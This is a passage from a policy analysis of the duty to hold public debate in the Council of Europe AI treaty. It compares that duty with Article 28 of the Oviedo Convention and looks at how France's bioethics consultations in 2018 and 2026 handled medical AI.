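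Moving "appropriate" weakens the duty more. In Article 28, the word describes only the discussion, which a state must hold. In the AI article, "as appropriate" qualifies the whole duty, so a government can say that no debate on a given question was appropriate. It could not easily say that about a fundamental question under the Oviedo Convention.

### The lost duty to consider the outcomes

The December draft contained a second sentence, later dropped, under which each party "shall take into due consideration the outcomes" of the discussions when making AI policy. It was in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not agreed. The sentence would not have obliged governments to follow what the public said, but it would have been the firmest part of the article because it contained neither "strive" nor "as appropriate". It would also have gone further than Article 28, which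 does not mention outcomes, and made part of the Guide's advice a treaty obligation.

The same draft contains an alternative, written by the Council's secretariat at the committee's request, that reduces the two sentences to one. Under it, important questions are to be "duly considered through public discussion and multi-stakeholder consultation". The adopted article follows this alternative closely. It no longer requires policy makers to consider the outcome of the debate, as the bracketed sentence did. It requires only that the questions be considered through the debate, so a government can hold one and then ignore the result.

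The words "duly considered" do add something to Article 28, because a token event at which nobody examines the question might pass as a public discussion but would not meet that standard. The gain is small compared with the duty that the committee gave up.

The drafts attribute wording only to the chair, the secretariat or the committee as a whole, so it would be a guess to blame a particular government, or the non-European participants as a group, for any of these changes. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, describes the treaty as containing trade-offs made to achieve consensus, and the softening of this article fits that description. The dates of the drafts show that "important", "as appropriate" and the bracketed sentence all entered the text between July and December 2023, and that the bracketed sentence was gone by May 2024.

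### What the two commentaries share

The AI article almost certainly derives from Article 28, judging by both its drafting history and its wording. CAHAI named Article 28 as a model, and the Committee of Ministers took note of CAHAI's paper when it ordered the treaty. The chair's first draft then reproduced whole phrases from Article 28. Questions were to be "the subject of appropriate public discussion", and the draft listed the social, economic, ethical and legal implications in the same order as the 1997 text. There is no explicit statement in the drafting documents that the chair copied Article 28.

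Someone who read only the finished treaty would not learn this. The three paragraphs on Article 19 in the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) do not mention the Oviedo Convention. The convention appears elsewhere in the report, but only in a long list of human rights treaties to which the negotiating states may belong.

Yet those three paragraphs follow the Oviedo commentary almost step by step. Both texts give the article's purpose as "to prompt the Parties" to create greater public awareness, then turn to ascertaining the views of society "as far as possible", and then call discussion and consultation "recommended". The AI treaty's drafters inserted "insofar as appropriate" after the first phrase and changed "must" to "should" in the second step.

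The Oviedo commentary lets states choose the procedure. The AI treaty's drafters gave them much more freedom, because they understood "as appropriate" to let each party determine "the topics, frequency and other modalities" of its consultations. A government that wanted to avoid an argument about facial recognition could hold its debate on AI in schools instead, and hold the next one ten years later. It would still have trouble defending a decision to hold no debate at all, because the freedom to choose how often to consult is hard to reconcile with never consulting.

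The AI commentary suggests better methods, though. Instead of ethics committees and the teaching of ethics, it lists surveys, workshops, focus groups, public hearings, citizen juries (small panels of ordinary people who hear evidence) and deliberative polling, in which a sample of the population is polled after studying and discussing an issue. It also lists expert panels and conferences, so a state could still choose a method without public participation. But the drafters write that engagement should include the general public, as well as industry, academics, national human rights institutions and civil society, and they ask for "meaningful" discussion.

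The commentary also kept ideas that negotiators had removed from the article. It refers to "fundamental and emerging questions", although the treaty now has "important" ones, and to the early stages of design, which had been the subject of another bracketed phrase in December. It also includes a version of the deleted sentence on outcomes, under which states "could" tell stakeholders how they had assessed the outcomes and incorporated them into policy. This wording presupposes that states will assess and incorporate the outcomes, and makes only the reporting optional. A citizen could quote it to a minister, but not as an obligation, because the explanatory report is no more authoritative than its Oviedo counterpart.

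Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In the commentary, the drafters "note the importance of public consultations" when governments discuss such measures. This remark could be useful because it is where the drafters come closest to specifying an occasion for debate, which neither Article 28 nor the Guide does clearly.

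### Private companies, research and national security

Article 19 refers to AI systems in general, but the treaty's scope may narrow it considerably. Parties must apply the treaty to AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. For other private activity, they can either apply Chapters II to VI, which include Article 19, or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. According to the explanatory report, such measures may be voluntary. Each party must declare its choice and may change its declaration later.

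A government that took the second route could argue that it has to seek public debate about AI in courts and welfare offices, but not about the chatbots that companies sell to consumers. One could reply that the state has a duty to hold public discussions whoever built the system. The government's argument seems stronger, because Article 3 defines what parties must apply the treaty to and Article 19 makes no exception.

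CAHAI originally wanted one set of rules for public and private actors, and the June 2022 draft provided for that. By December 2023 the negotiators were considering three competing options. The Parliamentary Assembly objected that the resulting text did not cover the two sectors equally, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The Assembly urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratified it.

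The treaty exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is available, its design and development come within the treaty in principle. Public debate should start earlier. The Guide envisages debate during research, and the commentary on Article 19 mentions early design, but a party has no clear duty to discuss a system until it is available. A state could still debate AI research, since Article 22 allows parties to give wider protection than the treaty requires.

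Parties also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. It covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. Article 19 would therefore apply to a debate on predictive policing but not to one on autonomous weapons.

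### Follow-up and entry into force

Parties to the AI treaty face more scrutiny than parties to the Oviedo Convention, which requires a state to report only if the Secretary General asks. Article 24 of the AI treaty requires each party to report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, which can hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the treaty. These recommendations are not binding, but the drafters expect parties to take them into account in good faith.

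How much this helps Article 19 depends on the report format, which the Conference decides. Parties must describe how they apply the treaty to public authorities and how they address risks from private actors. If the reporting form included a question about public debates, the Council of Europe would get the regular survey it lacks for Article 28. Otherwise, governments may well write about their legislation and leave out public debate.

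Two other provisions improve on the older treaty. Parties must set up or designate independent bodies, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee domestic compliance. They also cannot make reservations, except one that lets federal states respect their internal division of powers. Parties settle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means. Unlike the older treaty, the AI treaty does not give the European Court of Human Rights power to interpret it, but that power has done little for Article 28.

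The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius. Hernández Ramos explains in *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention* that its drafters designed it as a universal framework, so parties do not have to be members of the Council of Europe. Signing does not oblige a government to seek a public debate. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states.

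## How well the duty fits AI

Article 28 already covers some uses of AI. Software that reads scans or recommends treatments is a development of medicine, so parties to the Oviedo Convention presumably must ensure public discussion of the fundamental questions it raises, regardless of what happens to the AI treaty. France included medical AI in its 2018 and 2026 bioethics consultations, and the results give some idea of what a wider duty to debate AI could achieve.

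### AI in the French consultation of 2018

Earlier revisions of the French bioethics law had not dealt with AI, but CCNE made "artificial intelligence and robotics" one of its nine themes in 2018. CCNE counted 30 regional meetings on the theme, about a ninth of the total. Online, 4,512 people took part. They left 1,853 contributions, less than 3% of those on the site, but cast 21,350 votes on a list of propositions that CCNE had started and users could add to. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale called participation on the digital themes particularly weak, and took it as a sign of the uncertainty in which parliament would have to legislate.

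Participants in the meetings, many of them young, mostly agreed. They welcomed AI as an aid to diagnosis and a relief from repetitive work, provided that it never replaced the doctor, who should make the final decision. They disagreed about what robots should look like. Older people and future health workers wanted machines that did not resemble humans, to avoid distorting the relationship with the patient, while secondary school pupils thought a human appearance would make care less cold. Some also asked whether it was ethical to delay medical knowledge by refusing to use patients' data.

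CCNE noted that the meetings produced few concrete recommendations for the legislator. Contributors to the website were somewhat more specific. They wanted the law to divide liability between medical teams and the designers of AI, and they firmly rejected legal personality for robots. The most developed proposals on regulation came from public bodies such as CNIL, the data protection authority. Despite its invitations, CCNE heard only one specialised start-up, so the companies that build the systems were almost absent from the debate.

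### From the consultation to the 2021 law

In Opinion 129 (September 2018), CCNE called the spread of digital technology in health care irreversible and argued that using too little of it already led to unethical situations. It therefore asked for the greatest restraint in legislating, but wanted the law to include the principle of a "human guarantee", under which people supervise the use of digital tools in care. It also wanted patients to be told beforehand when AI is used, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE se méfie de l'intelligence artificielle*. Otherwise it preferred non-binding guidance, overseen by the national health authority.

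Parliament adopted at least one of these ideas. The 2021 bioethics law added an article on algorithms to the public health code. CCNE's *Rapport de synthèse* (2026) calls this article the main French text on the subject. The article requires that patients be told when a medical device that includes an algorithm is used for their prevention, diagnosis or care. It also provides for the professionals involved to know about the tool and have access to the data.

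This provision traces back to Opinion 129, but its link to the public debate is much weaker. In October 2018, David Gruson, founder of the initiative Ethik IA, told a parliamentary mission that his group had proposed two changes to the law, a duty to inform patients about algorithms and the human guarantee. He said CCNE had "relayed" both in its opinion (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 38*, 2018). Ethik IA, which brought together health professionals and people who worked on medical algorithms, had been active since 2017, before the consultation opened. Gruson had also co-chaired CCNE's expert group on AI, and by his account its conclusions supplied much of the opinion's digital section. The expert group's report, CCNE's *Numérique & santé* (2018), is dated 19 November, eight weeks after the opinion.

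CCNE says it took both the consultation and the expert group into account, and the two agreed on the main point. Participants wanted doctors to keep the final decision and doubted that patients could give informed consent to systems they did not understand. The meetings therefore gave CCNE evidence that the experts' proposals would be acceptable. As with assisted reproduction, participants supported a reform that others had already designed.

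The clearest institutional result was a separate ethics committee for digital technology, which CCNE had suggested. It began as a pilot in 2020. A ministerial decree made it permanent in May 2024, and the permanent committee has been operating since September 2025. This fits the Guide's advice to make a standing body responsible for public debate, and the new committee organised several debates in the 2026 round.

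### The 2026 round, judged by the Guide

AI was again a theme in 2026, this time together with digital technology and health. CCNE counted 30 regional meetings with 2,151 participants and held 22 hearings with associations, scientific societies and institutions.

In 2018, CCNE wrote in its glossary that general-purpose AI had no realistic application yet. By 2026, patients were asking chatbots outside the health system about their health, including their mental health. Secondary school pupils were particularly wary of this, especially those who had tried it. They said that chatbots could seem supportive while making distress worse.

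Yet CCNE found the lessons largely similar to those of 2018. Participants still favoured AI in medicine as long as humans remained in control, and they still worried about personal data and unequal access. CCNE itself had become less confident, and asked whether human control was realistic when the technology was changing so fast. It suggested that training professionals and the public to judge these tools critically might matter more. It also thought informed consent needed rethinking so that it would not become a formality.

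By the Guide's standards, this was a respectable debate with some familiar faults. CCNE chose the theme and drew up the questions, although the Guide recommends that participants help to frame them. The participants were again self-selected, and the practical arrangements could deter people. CHRU Tours' *Intelligence artificielle & prise de décision médicale* (2026) advertised one of the events, a "citizens' debate" on AI and medical decisions. It took place in a lecture theatre at the faculty of medicine on a Wednesday, from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. The programme included a presentation on an algorithm that predicts whether elderly patients will survive a critical respiratory infection, which is an excellent subject for public debate. But few people with ordinary jobs could have spent the day there, and the Guide warns that university buildings put off people with little schooling.

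CCNE had a better instrument available, a citizens' committee drawn by lot, but neither of the two questions in CCNE's *Avis du Comité citoyen des États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026) was about AI. The method can be used for AI, as Belgium did when it convened a citizens' panel on the subject during its 2024 presidency of the EU Council.

It is too early to judge the government's response. CCNE has summarized what people said at the AI meetings, but no decision has followed yet.

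### Whether the reasons for debate carry over

The bioethics committee wrote the Guide for biomedicine, so applying its reasons to AI is an inference. The Council of Europe's own text contains an objection to that inference. It says biomedicine differs from many other fields of technical change in its effects on human rights, because new biomedical techniques often affect people's integrity, dignity, privacy, freedom to choose, and fair and equal treatment.

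AI raises most of the same concerns, except mainly for bodily integrity. An algorithm that ranks job applicants or welfare claimants affects privacy, equity and non-discrimination at least as directly as many medical techniques do. Much office software, however, raises no serious concerns of this kind. This supports a duty limited to fundamental questions, as in Article 28, rather than a duty to debate AI in general.

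Two of the Guide's more specific reasons fit AI especially well. One concerns products that move from one field to another and escape the rules of both. The Guide notes that a device sold for non-medical purposes may fall outside medical device regulation. A general-purpose chatbot that people use for psychological support is a similar case. The other reason concerns people who decline a new technology. The committee feared that patients who refused to have their genome stored might lose access to the best available care. French participants raised a similar concern about connected health devices in 2018, and some wanted a right to refuse them and still receive the best alternative treatment. The same problem could arise wherever an employer, a bank or a public office normally deals with people through AI.

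Two groups have made the democratic argument directly about AI. In 2018, representatives of a religious or spiritual tradition told CCNE that a democracy should make such choices through collective deliberation and not reserve the design and regulation of algorithms for a minority. At a seminar that CCNE held with a hospital group and a university in May 2026, speakers wanted society to define ethical, legal and democratic rules before market forces alone set the rules. Neither group mentioned Article 28, but both gave a reason for a duty like it. If a government does nothing, companies will settle many of these questions through the products they choose to sell.

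### Systems built in other countries

A few companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, and a public debate in Lisbon or Tallinn has little influence over those companies. The problem is smaller in medicine, because a new treatment usually reaches patients through national regulators, hospitals and doctors, while a chatbot reaches people directly through a website.

In 2018 Gruson gave the French deputies the example of a patient with diabetes whose doctor suspects retinal damage and wants to refer them to an ophthalmologist. The patient instead asks for the image of their eye and emails it to an American company whose algorithm has a good reputation. Gruson used the example to argue against over-regulation, which he thought would push patients and doctors towards tools designed beyond the reach of French ethical rules and favour patients who could afford to pay. His argument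 also applies to public debates that lead to strict national rules, though he was not discussing public debate.

However, states control more than this objection suggests. They decide what public hospitals and schools buy, what doctors may rely on and what patients must be told. For example, the 2021 law attached duties to the use of algorithms in French health care, so it could apply wherever the developer was based. A single state would find it much harder to influence how a foreign company trains its models, or whether it builds them.

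For those questions, the debate would have to be international. In 2024, Connected by Data, an organisation that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data, published a paper on citizen deliberation about AI at the global level. Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, describes its five options:

| Option | How it would work | Where the results would go |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels meet before an international event and send delegates or rapporteurs | Scientific reports and global summits |
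| Global assembly | A core assembly drawn by lot from many countries, with self-organised community assemblies around it | AI policy and the wider public conversation about AI |
| Distributed dialogue | Partner organisations hold local dialogues under a common framework | A global report, and local decisions |
| Collective intelligence | Digital platforms support discussion among large numbers of people | Industry and policy makers |
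| Commissioning body | An expert group pays existing deliberative bodies to take up AI topics | Depends on the body commissioned |

As an example of the last option, Davies suggests that a standing citizens' assembly on climate change could discuss AI's environmental impact. This would presumably cost less than recruiting a new assembly, since the members and staff are already in place. A global assembly would have the strongest claim to speak for people everywhere, but it would be the hardest to organise, and there is no world government to respond to its recommendations.

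Of the five options, distributed dialogue fits Article 28 best. Each state could meet its duty by holding a national debate about decisions its own government can make, and the combined results would influence companies abroad more than any single national report. Denmark's four regional meetings in 2008 worked similarly on a small scale. But none of the five options would oblige a company to respond. Collective intelligence is the only one with industry as a named audience, and it uses open recruitment as well as deliberate selection, so it could attract campaigners, as the French website did.

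### Models that change faster than laws

France's consultation closed in April 2018, the resulting law passed in August 2021, and the next consultation took place in 2026. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after the law passed. The law's article on algorithms deals with medical devices used in a patient's care, so it probably does not help someone who consults a chatbot alone at home. Many French people were using chatbots before they could discuss them in a bioethics consultation.

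This is a serious difficulty for a duty modelled on Article 28, which requires consultation on a "possible" application. Even in 2018, France's consultation was late for some uses. Robots were already taking part in surgery, and CCNE reported that algorithms could detect abnormalities in brain scans at least as accurately as radiologists.

Some people would draw the opposite conclusion and want less delay for the sake of debate. Gruson told the deputies that even the six months needed to set up a national regulator for algorithms could do France irreparable harm. He thought the dangers of medical AI were still mostly potential, whereas the health system's failure to use its data was already hurting patients. He cited people with kidney failure, many of whom travelled to a dialysis centre three times a week although home dialysis or a transplant would have suited them better. Some participants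 in the 2026 meetings also wanted rapid adoption, while others wanted strict precaution and rules in advance.

Gruson's argument is stronger against slow legislation than against debate, since a hospital can use a tool while the public discusses it. But allowing that means giving up the requirement to consult before use, at least for tools whose harm can be reversed. A state could keep the requirement for uses whose harm is hard to undo, such as letting an algorithm decide which patients enter intensive care.

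The similarity of the two French rounds also weakens the objection. Participants said much the same about human control, data and equality in 2018 and 2026, although the technology had changed greatly. People's views about who should make a medical decision seem to last longer than any particular AI model, so a debate about principles can remain useful for years, unlike one about the merits of a given product. The practicality of the favoured principle did change, as CCNE's new doubts about human control show. A standing body could review this every year and call a larger debate when its conclusion changed. This would be close to the continuous debate that the Guide recommends, and much quicker than waiting for the next bioethics law.

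### Secret information

Governments and companies withhold some information about AI that could help an attacker or is commercially valuable. The AI treaty's exemptions for defence and national security also limit Article 19. A public debate on these subjects may therefore lack the most important facts.

Secrecy about how an algorithm was built matters less when the public wants to know how well it works. Gruson opposed publishing the code of medical algorithms because he thought it would discourage investment and help less scrupulous competitors without benefiting patients. He preferred regular checks by people. Under one of his proposals, a panel of doctors, carers and patients' representatives would meet every two or three months to review twenty or thirty diagnoses made by an algorithm, with a second opinion from a human. Such a panel could report its findings to the public without revealing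 the code.

That approach would not work for military systems, or for a model with dangerous abilities that a government has discovered and wants to conceal. Citizens could still debate who may see the secret information, how long it should stay secret and when parliament must be told, as they can for the intelligence services. But they would be debating oversight rather than the risk itself, which is a real loss. Here AI fits the duty less well than most of biomedicine, where researchers usually publish their results and regulators expect to see the evidence.

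### Debates with nothing left to decide

Public debate can also do harm if it makes a decision that has already been made look democratic. The Guide warns against holding debates as a formality, and the French consultations suggest that this danger is greater with AI.

In both rounds, CCNE treated the spread of AI in medicine as something it would be wrong to refuse. In 2018, when some participants suggested slowing it down, CCNE replied in its conclusions that this might be considered unethical. In 2026, CCNE went further in its account of the questions for debate, saying that the development was irreversible and that refusing it because of the risks would be "contrary to ethics", since patients were already benefiting. CCNE may well be right about diagnostic software. But a committee that organises a debate should leave that judgement to the participants, or tell them plainly that it is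 not open for discussion and why, as the Guide advises. Otherwise their support for AI "under human control" is weak evidence that they accept AI in medicine, because refusing it was not presented as an acceptable option.

The remedy is to ask about a decision that somebody is going to make. The 2026 hearings and meetings produced several candidates. A scientific society wanted only dermatologists, and the practices where they work, to be allowed to buy systems that map patients' skin, because other users were sending people for unnecessary surgery. An institution wanted patients to have a right to an assessment made without AI where their situation justified it. Some young people at workshops in the south of France wanted to ban certain uses of AI for the youngest children. Parliament or a ministry could accept or reject each of these proposals, and would have to give its reasons if it had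 promised to respond. The proposals are also small enough for 30 people drawn by lot to study in nine days.

Public procurement offers more opportunities of this kind, because it has a date, a budget and an official who signs the contract. A city that plans to buy software for allocating school places could consult parents before it issues the tender, while it can still change the requirements or decide not to buy. Bans are also a suitable subject, since the AI treaty already requires parties to assess whether they need them. A government can more easily ignore a general debate on the future of AI, although such a debate may draw a larger audience.
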